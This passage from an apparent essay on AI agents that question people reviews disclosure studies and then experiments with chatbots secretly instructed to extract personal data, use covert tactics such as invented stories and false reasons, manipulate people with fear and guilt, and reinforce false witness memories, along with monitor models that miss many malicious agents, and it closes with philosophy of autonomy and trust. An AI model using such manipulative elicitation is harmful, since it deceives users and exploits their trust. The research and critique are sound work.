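A more serious doubt is whether the sensors work. Thomasen's argument assumes that bodily reactions reveal what people know, but American and Canadian courts have rejected polygraph results as unreliable. If the sensors are unreliable, nervous travellers with nothing to hide would face extra screening, which is a different injustice. Reading people's bodies therefore needs a stricter rule whether or not it works. Thomasen suggests leaving out the sensors and questions that could detect hidden knowledge, or getting the person's consent. She also points out that even an accurate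 machine would harm a refugee who can escape a repressive country only by deceiving its border guards.

### What people tell computers

A machine may not need sensors to gather information if people confide in it more readily than in each other. Weizenbaum suspected this after watching people use ELIZA in the 1960s. By 2000 the idea had commercial uses. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) cites Moon's study from that year, *Intimate Exchanges: Using Computers to Elicit Self-Disclosure from Consumers*. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) lists Lucas and colleagues (2014) among the researchers who explored automated spoken interviews as a way to get people to disclose more.

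*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that people who believed they were dealing with a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and less effort to make a good impression. Raters also judged them more willing to disclose. If this were always true, people would reveal more to a machine than to a person asking the same question, which would be a simple argument for stricter rules.

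Some recent work does support the old view. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of a system for improving health habits, participants told the system about things like a relative's death. One explained that the system was "not an actual person". In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, many young people said they felt less anxious about using a chatbot than about seeing a human therapist. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of 188 people, found that oversharing was common in chatbot interviews on a sensitive topic. Letting people edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help reduced the amount of personally identifying information in it.

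Other results are less clear. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as money and crime with an AI as with a human. Nearly all of them must have been equally comfortable with both, because only six people in the second survey preferred the AI, and none in the first. The AI in Rogers and Carlsen's experiment got about 65% more text from each student, but it asked more than twice as many questions, so the average answer was probably shorter.

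Alsaad and colleagues found that people said they would be less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a doctor, contrary to the old view that people disclose more to machines. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question, "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor face to face, 4.23 with a doctor by computer and 3.85 with a chatbot. Participants also didn't feel less inhibited with the chatbot.

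The experiment is weaker evidence against chatbots than it looks. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor communicating by computer was not statistically significant, so communicating through a screen may have mattered more than communicating with a machine. Many participants in the doctor-by-computer group also seem to have thought they were dealing with a machine. The group's average agreement that they had chatted with one was 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group. Participants also only imagined the conversation, so nobody actually disclosed anything.

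People may also disclose more to a machine as they spend more time with it. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks and disclosed more as the weeks went by. The same researchers had earlier found that people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot.

A plausible explanation for the mixed results is that a machine reduces the fear of being judged but not the fear of what will happen to the information. Someone embarrassed about their grief may therefore tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person, while a debtor afraid of losing part of his wages has no reason to. If so, people's readiness to confide in a machine matters most for friendly agents that ask about private feelings, and least for debt collectors and police. However, none of these studies tested debtors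 or suspects.

Making the machine seem more human has mixed effects. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* cites evidence that more conversational chatbots get people to disclose more, but also make them slightly more inclined to give answers that sound good. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports that one chatbot that revealed things about itself encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, while another revealed a great deal and still failed to create intimacy.

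People who confide in a machine because it can't judge them may forget that the organization using it might judge them for what they say. Calo gives the example of a potential recruit who asks SGT Star, the Army's recruiting chatbot, about the policy on gay soldiers, who at the time could not serve openly. He might never ask a human recruiter that question, and it was unclear whether the Army could use the transcript to reject him.

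Telling a machine a secret can do harm even if no human ever reads it, because software can use it to turn down a loan or a job application. Before an agent asks about anything sensitive, it should therefore say who will receive the answer and what they may use it for. This is more than we usually ask of a human recruiter, whose uniform and desk already show who he works for and why he is asking.

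### Nobody to plead with

Fogg also worried that computers "can affect emotions but can't be affected by them", and that they can't take responsibility for an error. If the man tells a human collector that his daughter is in hospital, the collector may drop the subject or at least feel bad about going on. The agent may say it is sorry and ask again where he works.

Pleading with a language model can have some effect, since its replies depend on what people tell it, and the agency can instruct it to stop when someone mentions an illness. But the agency has to decide beforehand which pleas will count, and it can't foresee every situation that would move a decent person.

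A human collector's mercy depends on the collector's mood and on how sympathetic the debtor sounds, so a fixed rule might treat people more fairly. The stronger complaint is that the man can't reach anyone who can make an exception and be held responsible for refusing one. A deployer can fix this by giving him a quick way to reach a person with that authority. This requirement is stricter than the one for human collectors only because a human collector is already a person, though many human collectors can't make exceptions either.

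### Complete records

The last argument for a looser standard is that an agent can record every word, so a deployer can allow it more freedom and correct any abuse later. But for some people the correction comes too late. A log can prove that the agent threatened a debtor, but by then his creditors may already know where he works.

Machine records can also be wrong or hard to challenge. Gless, in *Introduction to Human–Robot Interaction and Procedural Issues in Criminal Justice*, describes a scandal in Denmark, where prosecutors used phone records as evidence of whom people had called and where they had been. In 2019 the data turned out to be flawed, partly because some phone companies had changed how they processed it without the police knowing. Most of the errors were human. The authorities ordered a review of more than 10,000 cases, and several people left prison as a result. Gless adds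 that defendants have great difficulty testing evidence from AI systems, because the systems may be unable to produce an explanation of their results and may be protected by trade secrets.

A chat log is much easier to read than phone data, but it may leave out the agent's instructions, the model version and any sensor readings. Without the instructions, a reviewer could see that the agent had threatened to phone the man's mother but not whether anyone had told it to. The agency would also hold the log, and it has little reason to show the man what the log contains.

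A full record that an independent reviewer can read makes a questioner more trustworthy. But a human collector whose calls are all recorded and open to review would deserve the same trust, so this is a reason to record every questioner, not to give machines more freedom.

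## What experiments show about machines that elicit information

Experiments on machines that question people have mostly tested sympathy, helpfulness and deceit. Chatbots in these experiments got a lot of personal information from people who had come to talk about something else. There is far less evidence on what happens when a machine frightens people.

### Blunt and sympathetic chatbots

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three language models with one of four behaviors. The ordinary chatbot wasn't instructed to collect anything. The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information throughout the conversation. The benefit-offering chatbot dealt with the user's request before asking. The sympathetic chatbot did the same, and also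 offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured users that it wouldn't judge them and would keep their answers confidential.

Participants could talk about anything they liked. They knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and the researchers explained the real purpose afterwards. Software counted the personal facts in each conversation, using a list of 103 kinds of information, from names to credit card numbers.

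The researchers also checked whether people had told the truth about giving false data. They randomly sampled 70 people who admitted giving false data and 70 who said their data was real, and compared what they had told the chatbot with the recruitment company's records. Only 61 of the 140 had mentioned something that the records covered, such as their age or country. Of these, 57 had described their honesty correctly, including 40 who had correctly admitted giving false data.

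| Chatbot | Personal facts collected | Conversations in which people expressed discomfort | Confirmed givers of false data | Trust, compared with the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Not given | 3 | – |
| Direct | Most | 33.6% | 16 | Lower |
| Benefit-offering | About as many as the direct one | 19% | 17 | Lower |
| Sympathetic | Fewer than those two, more than the ordinary one | None | 4 | No significant difference |

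Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic strategy the most effective, although it collected less information than the two blunter ones. Whether they are right depends on what the deployer wants. Suppose a direct chatbot gets ten answers from someone, six of them true, while a sympathetic one gets six answers, all true. The deployer of the direct chatbot doesn't know which six are true. A thief who needs one real name would prefer the sympathetic chatbot, while an advertiser building rough profiles of a million people might prefer the direct one. The experiment can't show which chatbot collected the most true answers, because the researchers checked a sample of people and not every answer.

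Few people lied to the sympathetic chatbot. This is impressive mainly in comparison with the direct and benefit-offering chatbots, which asked for personal information about as often. The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for any, so people had few opportunities to lie to it.

The difference seems to come partly from how well the questions fitted the conversation. When one participant wanted advice about changing jobs, the benefit-offering chatbot asked for a name and an age, but the participant had expected questions about skills. A direct chatbot asked people where they lived and then which city or area, and one user wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Some people protected themselves by giving an obvious pseudonym or naming only a continent. The sympathetic chatbot's questions usually followed from what the person had just said, although a few people found its stories inauthentic.

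The sympathetic chatbot combined empathy with a promise of confidentiality, and the experiment didn't test them separately, so it doesn't show that kindness alone gets honest answers. The promise may account for much of the effect, and it would be a lie if a deployer were harvesting the data.

The researchers had expected the benefit-offering chatbot to collect the most personal data, but it tied with the direct one. This may be because the two behaved alike. In 54.1% of its conversations, the direct chatbot also helped the user before asking for personal data, though nobody had instructed it to.

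The researchers also tested an ordinary web form that offered people a more personalised chat in return for personal data. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three data-gathering chatbots. Conversation probably explains some of this gap, but timing may too, because people saw the form before the chatbot had done anything for them.

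The largest of the three language models collected significantly more information than the smaller two. People who used it were more likely to think it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. All three models were much weaker than those now in use, so the experiment may understate what a current model could collect. But each person had only one conversation, and participants may have trusted the chatbot because a university was running the study.

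### Tactics that adapt to the person

Getting one particular fact from a person is harder for a chatbot than collecting whatever comes up. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) had chatbots help people with questions about study, work or daily life while covertly seeking target information, such as financial or medical details. The 84 participants were Chinese, mostly young and technically trained, and each held nine conversations.

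The chatbots used four tactics. They could drift from a harmless topic to a private one, make a wrong assumption that the person would want to correct, mention what other people do, or give a misleading reason for asking. Some chatbots always used the same tactic and others picked one at random. An adaptive version estimated from the conversation how willing and able the person was to disclose, and chose a tactic to match. The researchers also had the software reword replies to make the questioning less noticeable.

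The adaptive chatbot got the targeted kind of information in 73.3% of its conversations. Choosing tactics at random succeeded in 56.8%. The success rates of the fixed tactics ranged from 46.2% to 63.3%, with the misleading reason highest. A comparison chatbot that had the same hidden target but used none of the tactics succeeded in 32.7%.

The paper's headline result is a 205.4% increase in success, but this uses a different success rate for the comparison chatbot, 20.2%. Compared with 32.7%, the average success rate of the six approaches is about 75% higher. The groups were also small. Half of the design involved chatbots with no particular target, so there were 14 combinations of tactic and setting, averaging six people each. The adaptive chatbot's lead over the misleading reason is roughly five conversations. The experiment is fairly good evidence that such tactics work, but weak evidence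 about which works best.

Whether a chatbot had a target made the most difference for sensitive information. Chatbots looking for details people use to prove their identity got some in 43.7% of conversations, while chatbots with no target never did. In one conversation, a student who kept getting distracted from revision gave a phone number because the chatbot offered to set up reminders, a service that didn't exist. In another, a worker refused to give a password because it was against company policy. The chatbot's excuse for wanting the password was as plausible as the offer of reminders, so following a fixed rule may have protected the worker better than judging the excuse would have.

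Zhang and colleagues conclude that people failed to detect the manipulation and even trusted the chatbot more. The evidence for greater trust comes from conversations without a target, in which people rated the adaptive chatbot as more trustworthy than the comparison chatbot. When the chatbots had a target, the ratings didn't differ significantly. The comparison chatbot was also trying to get information without being noticed, so these ratings can't show that people trusted the adaptive chatbot as much as they would trust an honest assistant.

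The evidence that people didn't notice is also indirect, because it comes from their ratings and comments. People can notice that a chatbot is trying to get information from them and not mind. One participant found it "hard to refuse the chatbot due to its enthusiastic appearance", which sounds more like social pressure than ignorance. The researchers didn't check whether participants' answers were true, though participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information.

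The researchers left out fear because they judged that it would create high-pressure or unnatural conversations and risk immediate detection. That was sensible for a study of stealth, but it leaves open whether fear would have worked. A collection agency that doesn't mind being noticed would have no such reason to avoid using fear.

### An AI debt collector

Borrowers who are late with a payment have more at stake in answering a machine's questions than paid volunteers do. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI callers who phoned such borrowers for a Chinese online lender, mostly about debts that fell overdue in 2021 and 2022. The AI followed a script, sorted borrowers' answers into seven types, and spoke in a synthetic voice that people could easily recognise as a machine's.

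Each month, the lender randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time. AI phoned half of these borrowers for the first four days of calling, and then humans took over. Humans phoned the other half throughout.

After four days, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. Once humans took over, the gap shrank to 2 points within five days, but it was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

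It is surprising that four days of phone calls had such a lasting effect. When human callers started poorly because they phoned at a weekend or were inexperienced, later callers soon made up most or all of the loss. Choi and colleagues therefore suspect that contact with a machine is damaging in itself. However, even the weaker human calls worked much better than the AI's, so the researchers can't rule out that equally ineffective humans would have done the same damage.

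The AI collected less partly because it called less often. Humans made 29% more calls on the first day and left less time between them. But the researchers' estimates suggest that the timing of calls explains only about 1.7 points of the AI's 8.8-point shortfall that day.

Human callers also put more pressure on borrowers through their families and colleagues. Borrowers had to name two "emergency contacts" when they registered, and until April 2022, human callers soon began phoning these contacts more often than the AI did. The lender then stopped both from phoning contacts during the first three days of calling, and the AI's deficit at the end of those days fell from 13.3 to 9.4 points. Phoning contacts therefore seems to have been effective, but the lender had also improved its AI, which may explain part of the change.

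Borrowers were also less likely to promise the AI that they would pay. About 44% of those who answered did so, 21 percentage points fewer than promised a human. Promises to the AI also seem to have meant less. Borrowers who promised a human were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who talked to a human and made no promise. Among borrowers who talked to the AI, the difference was only 13 points.

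Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine. The figures fit this, but borrowers chose whether to promise, and those who promised the AI may have been less serious from the start. The AI's script may also have contributed. Its calls were about half a minute shorter than human calls made at the same time of day, although people were no more likely to hang up in the first ten seconds. A caller that can't follow a complicated explanation is unlikely to work out a repayment with someone, though current language models can follow such explanations much better.

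The lender's experience is limited evidence about elicitation because the lender wanted payment, not information. An AI that is bad at collecting money could still be good at getting people to disclose facts. A debtor who grudgingly promises to pay may never do so, but one who names his employer just to end the call can't take the information back, even if he feels no obligation to the machine.

The AI warned borrowers about further calls, damage to their credit records and escalating collection measures, and sometimes mentioned that the company might inform their emergency contacts. This is closer to intimidation than anything in the disclosure experiments. But human callers also warned borrowers about the consequences, and the study compared AI callers with human callers rather than calls with and without warnings. Its results therefore don't show whether the AI's warnings led borrowers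 to pay more than a simple reminder of the payment date would have.

### Appeals to fear and guilt

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly arguing for one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side. The researchers measured whether people changed their views and whether they would act on them, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

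In the policy discussions, another language model searched the replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. An agency that tells an agent only to get an answer should therefore expect some manipulation, even if it also forbids lying.

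In the policy and investment discussions, people who talked to the model changed their minds more often than people who read the cards. But on most measures, the model did no better when instructed to manipulate people than when given only a hidden goal. It was least effective on supplements, where people also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

Appeals to fear and guilt went with less change in people's views and actions. Casting blame on other groups and raising doubts about the person's surroundings went with more change in their views. (These are the corrected results, since the researchers found an error in how they had originally filtered the data.)

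The researchers didn't assign fear appeals at random, so these correlations don't establish that frightening people backfires. It may, but the model could also have used fear appeals because people were already resisting. The researchers treated the correlations as exploratory.

The fear was also different from the fear a threat creates. People can dispute a warning that a policy will ruin farmers, but a debtor has a reason to comply with an agent that threatens to phone his mother, even if he disagrees with everything it has told him. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and choices, not disclosure, so their results offer little reassurance about a machine that threatens people to make them talk.

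Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a reason to be careful about generalising. Zhang and colleagues studied Chinese students, and Zhan and colleagues studied mostly Western participants, so their findings may not apply to people elsewhere either.

### Changing what a witness remembers

People can also give false answers when they are trying to tell the truth. They know their own age, so the main risk in asking for it is that they will lie. But a witness may be unsure whether a robber had a car, and the way a machine asks about it can lead the witness to a false answer.

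*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this problem. In the experiment, 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions on a form, and others answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot or a language model. Five of the questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. A control group answered no misleading questions.

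The researchers had told the language model to agree with witnesses' answers and reinforce them. If a witness said yes to the question about the camera, the model confirmed the mistake, added details and praised the witness for being observant. All four groups then took a memory test, which they repeated a week later.

| Questioner | False details accepted at first, out of five | After a week |
|---|---|---|
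| None (control) | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Agreeing language model | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The scripted chatbot and the language model asked the same questions, so the difference between 1.34 and 1.82 is the best estimate of what agreement and praise added. The misleading questions themselves caused much of the total effect, since even people who filled in the form made twice as many errors as the control group. The scripted chatbot misled people somewhat more than the form, but that difference was not statistically significant. After a week, the gap between the language model and the control group had narrowed because the control group made more mistakes than before. But people who had talked to the language model were still more confident in their false memories than the control group.

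Chan and colleagues tested a deliberately bad interviewer, so their results don't show that every AI interviewer distorts memory. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment that compared honest and misleading chatbots. The misleading chatbots produced the most false memories and also made people less confident in their true ones, but the researchers tested only immediate recall.

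Newer work looks at language models that nobody has told to mislead. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, showed 28 people a 36-second robbery video and asked them to write a witness statement with GPT's help. The study compared GPT's default behaviour with a version that followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. With the protocol, people who felt they remembered the event clearly were more likely to remember it correctly. With the default version, people who felt sure of their memory were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. People also judged the intruder more harshly when they used the default version.

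This suggests that a good protocol helps witnesses judge how reliable their own memories are. The study is very small, though, and had no group that wrote statements without AI, so it can't show whether either version was better or worse than no help.

Milne and May reported in 2026 that, in their ongoing research, witnesses recalled events less accurately and made more errors after using sycophantic AI, which validates and elaborates what users say. This is consistent with the 2024 experiment, but their article gives no figures, so readers can't compare the size of the effect with Chan and colleagues'. Milne and May warn that nobody knows how such systems affect children, trauma survivors or people with cognitive disabilities. The question has become more urgent because the British government opened a national centre for AI in policing in June 2026, and an official review had already proposed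 more use of AI in investigative interviews.

Sympathetic chatbots made people comfortable and apparently more truthful about themselves by validating what they said. But this validation is dangerous in an interview about a crime, because the interviewer should not agree with a witness who is wrong.

### Tactics still untested on people

None of these studies randomly assigned people to machines that did or did not openly threaten them. None tested veiled threats, or false accusations like those human experimenters have used to get confessions from students. There is also little evidence on exhaustion. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study spent about 50 minutes in total on nine conversations and could end each one when they liked, which is far less tiring than being questioned through the night.

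The effect of repeated questioning after a clear refusal is another gap in the research. Some of Zhan and colleagues' direct chatbots kept probing, but the study didn't vary how often the chatbots did so. The chatbot that failed to get the worker's password dropped the subject at once. It would be useful to know how many people give in when asked a third or fourth time, and how many of them then tell the truth.

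The experiments also didn't test an honest chatbot that gives good reasons for its requests and accepts a refusal. The direct chatbot asked openly for personal data, but it had no instructions to explain who wanted the data and why. Without that comparison, we don't know how much information a deployer would lose by giving up manipulation.

Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, used language models to play both malicious assistants and the users they tried to steer towards bad decisions. When an assistant openly opposed what a user wanted, the user often pointed out the manipulation and refused. Subtler methods worked better, and users gave in more often when the conversation was longer and the assistant had planned ahead.

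This may not support Zhang and colleagues' view that overt tactics are easy to notice and resist, because open disagreement differs from intimidation and a simulated user has no wages, family or job to lose. A real person may comply with a threat precisely because they recognise it immediately.

Pi and colleagues also tested whether another language model could detect the malicious assistants. When it had to answer yes or no, it almost never flagged an honest assistant, but it missed 73% of the malicious ones on average. When it instead rated each conversation from 0 to 10, and even a low score counted as suspicious, it missed only 20%. The model did best on financial decisions, perhaps because false investment claims and pressure to buy are easier to recognise than subtle advice about a friendship.

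Researchers could fill some of these gaps safely. In a staged experiment, a machine could accuse students of breaking a rule, with the same safeguards and explanation afterwards as in experiments with human accusers. An ethics committee would be much less likely to approve a realistic threat to someone's family or livelihood. A lender that already uses AI to warn borrowers could compare a mild warning with a frightening one across thousands of calls, and it might never publish the results.

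## What these tactics do to autonomy and trust

A bank's chatbot is helping a woman close her late mother's account. The bank has told it to find out how much customers will inherit, so the sales department can offer them investments, and not to say why it is asking. The chatbot tells her about an invented customer who found it a relief to talk over her plans for the money. The woman is glad of the company. She says she will inherit £40,000 and may train as a nurse. The bank later drops its sales campaign and deletes her answer before anyone reads it. She never finds out, and she remembers the conversation fondly.

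The bank did not harm this woman. If it still wronged her, the usual explanation is that it interfered with her autonomy, which is her capacity to decide by her own reasons, including what to reveal and to whom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms people, because manipulating people for their own benefit still seems to need an excuse.

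### Under someone else's will

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. This requires the mental ability to form plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's control. Coercion usually reduces someone's options, and manipulation distorts how they decide. Raz holds that both also subject one person's will to another's, which makes them objectionable even when they have little practical effect. For example, a collection agency's texts may keep a debtor awake no more than traffic does, but the agency is using them to try to determine what he says.

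*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this account deeply relational, meaning that people's autonomy depends partly on how others treat them. The account can therefore explain how the bank wronged the woman without her feeling wronged. The bank decided what she would talk about and arranged the conversation so that she would. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators wrong people by making their ability to decide serve the manipulators' ends. The bank's plan depended on the woman thinking about whether to mention the money, and she did think about it.

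Raz's explanation requires that she was subject to somebody's will. Suppose the bank had asked the chatbot only to close accounts, and the chatbot had brought up the inheritance unprompted. Nobody at the bank would have wanted the answer. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, argue that how people feel a system treats them matters morally, whatever the system can intend. They mention people who felt publicly shamed by a self-checkout machine, although these people knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant any offence.

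This doesn't help with the woman at the bank, who felt well treated. On Raz's view, the bank would subject her to its will only if its staff found the £40,000 figure in a log and decided to use it. Until then, its chatbot would have a serious fault, but nobody would be controlling her.

### Glad to have told

In a 1971 essay on free will, Harry Frankfurt suggests asking instead whether people want to be moved by the desires that move them. He compares two drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings. One hates his craving and struggles against it, while the other is content with his and would try to restore it if it faded. Only the contented addict acts on a desire he has made his own. Later philosophers developed this idea into an account of autonomy as acting on desires one endorses.

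The account works well for open pressure. A debtor who names his employer to stop the texts, while wishing he could hold out, resembles the unwilling addict. But the woman at the bank wanted to talk and was happy that she wanted to, so by this test the bank did not undermine her autonomy. That is hard to accept, because it implies that the better an agent is at making people pleased to confide in it, the less objectionable its tactics are.

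John Christman proposed fixing this by asking whether the person would have resisted if they had seen how their desire came about. If the woman had learned that the other customer was invented, she might have laughed or been furious. On this test, the same tactic could violate one customer's autonomy but not another's, and the bank couldn't know whose without telling them about it.

Autonomy may also include a claim to respect, which others can violate without affecting anyone's desires. *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of work on autonomy, gives the example of parents who keep secretly choosing their adolescent daughter's clothes, car and home, and surprising her with them. She can still examine her tastes and identify with them, but her parents violate her autonomy by treating her as though she couldn't choose for herself. She might love the car, just as the woman enjoyed the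 chat.

Sarah Buss doubts that these tactics have much to do with autonomy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she argues that manipulators leave their targets a choice and usually count on them to make it. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves much of it. Her opponents can reply that false beliefs make people worse at getting what they have chosen to pursue. They can also reply that the woman chose to tell a sympathetic helper about her inheritance but never had the chance to decide whether to tell the sales department.

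Manipulation can even support someone's autonomy. A woman who has firmly decided to leave a violent partner might hesitate when a helpline's agent asks for her new address so that it can send help. If the agent gets the address by making her feel guilty about her children, it may protect the life she has chosen, and many people would forgive it. But honest persuasion would be better, if it could work. A defender of autonomy can explain this by saying that the agent interfered with one decision to protect a more important one.

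### Where the information goes

Choosing who knows what is part of running one's own life. People tell their doctor things they keep from their boss, and these choices help distinguish one relationship from another. It may therefore seem that the bank took away the woman's control over her information.

In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy should be measured by whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone gave it, rather than by how much control that person has over it. She calls this "contextual integrity". A norm specifies who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness, even without asking her first. If the doctor tells her employer instead, only the recipient has changed,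 but the doctor has breached the norm.

The woman gave her information to a service for bereaved customers, but the bank collected it for sales. This breaches the norms of the setting, though only slightly, since nobody in sales read it. It would have been a breach even if the chatbot had asked a plain question without making anyone up.

An agent can also manipulate someone into sharing information that then goes only where it should. Suppose a hospital's agent makes up a story about another patient to get a man to admit how much he drinks, and passes the answer to his doctor. It's appropriate for his doctor to have this information, but the agent has still tricked the man. Nissenbaum could object to the trick by counting "freely given" among the terms on which patients talk to hospitals. But someone would then have to say which tactics make an answer less than free, so contextual integrity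 can't replace an account of manipulation.

Nissenbaum's approach also gives less guidance in new settings. Hospitals and banks have had a long time to develop norms, but a companion chatbot has something in common with a friend, a diary and a shop, which all have different norms. She would ask which flows of information serve the purposes of the setting, but users and companies may disagree about what a companion chatbot is for.

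Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. In the bank's case, contextual integrity plausibly gives the woman a right not to have a service for the bereaved collect her information for sales. A separate right is harder to find in the hospital's case, unless patients have a right to be asked honest questions.

The bank wronged the woman, though not gravely. She enjoyed the conversation, but that doesn't show she agreed to what the bank was doing. The bank could have told her that the sales department wanted to know, and if she had answered anyway, she would have had nothing to complain about.

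### Who can betray trust

The woman also trusted the bank's chatbot, which is different from relying on it. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it fails, but it hasn't betrayed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that Annette Baier used this difference in 1986 to separate trust from reliance, writing that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most later philosophers have overlooked the milder possibility of letting someone down.

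Baier holds that trusting someone means counting on that person's goodwill. A chatbot can produce kind words, but if it has no goodwill, trusting it in her sense is a mistake, and it can only disappoint people, as a clock can, not betray them. Richard Holton instead connects trust with a readiness to feel betrayed. Users may well feel betrayed by a chatbot, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot is what betrayed them.

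Katherine Hawley's account is more useful here because it doesn't depend on motives. In her view, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. Her partner might rely on her to cook every evening, but if he knows she hasn't committed to it, she doesn't betray him by not cooking. Commitments can be implicit, and they can come with a role.

Suppose the bank's chatbot had added, "This stays between us." The chatbot doesn't control the bank's records, so only the bank can keep or break that promise. That makes the promise the bank's, even if nobody there approved the words. If the bank discovers the promise and uses the customer's answer anyway, it betrays her. If it never checks what its chatbot promises, it at least lets her down. The bank keeps the promise if it discovers it and deletes the answer without using it.

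People who give an agent information may not know whom they are relying on to protect it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts, who noted that one agent may combine a model, tools, stored memories and services from several organisations. A customer can't sensibly trust a company she has never heard of to keep her secrets. The company that deploys the agent chose the others and presents the agent as its own, so it should answer to the customer for what they do with her information.

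### Trust that a tactic produced

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence against defending a persuasive agent on the grounds that users trust it, as companies may want to do. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice, for example about managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer people towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions, using tactics like flattery and false authority.

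About half of the participants got warnings. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked the manipulative replies, and participants could open a label to see the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other participants talked to the same chatbot without warnings.

People without warnings rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 5.02 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.51 among people with warnings. They also moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot promoted, while people with warnings moved 3.3 points. A survey of only the unwarned users would therefore have found fairly high trust in a chatbot designed to mislead them.

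A person's trust can be reasonable given their evidence and still be misplaced. A tactic that controls the evidence can produce such trust, so a high trust rating may show only that the tactic worked. Baier suggested a better test, which is whether the trust would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. The bank relied on the woman not knowing about the sales campaign, so its relationship with her fails this test.

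Smith and colleagues came close to running this test when they told everyone what the chatbot had been doing. People who had seen no warnings then rated the accuracy of its advice at 3.93 on average, down from 4.91. Their intention to follow at least some of the advice fell less, from 4.24 to 3.63. Some may have found good advice among the bad, or been reluctant to give up a view they had just adopted. Trust that remains after disclosure is therefore better evidence of fair influence than trust without disclosure, but it doesn't prove that the influence was fair.

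### One's own assistant and somebody else's

Suppose a woman took Friday off work. Her own digital assistant, which her employer pays for, says, "You can tell me, I only want to help," and then passes her reason to the employer. In another version, the employer's agent phones her and says that unexplained absences look bad.

The employer's agent pressures her, but she knows it works for her employer and may never have trusted it. She mainly stands to lose her freedom to decide what to say. Her own assistant hardly pressures her at all, but its role implies a commitment to serve her, which the company behind it breaks. She may afterwards hesitate to give the assistant information it needs to be useful.

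An assistant can also draw on its history with a user. Alberts and colleagues point out that an agent may upset people more if it has got to know them over time and then seems to exploit something sensitive they told it. They give "Why are you ignoring me?" as an example of emotional pressure. That question could work coming from an assistant that someone has talked to every day for a year, though it would be absurd coming from a stranger's agent.

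The company has a commercial reason to keep its users happy, and some philosophers would count that towards its trustworthiness. Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people take others' interests into account because they want the relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. The same objection applies to a company that helps its users so that they will keep supplying personal information.

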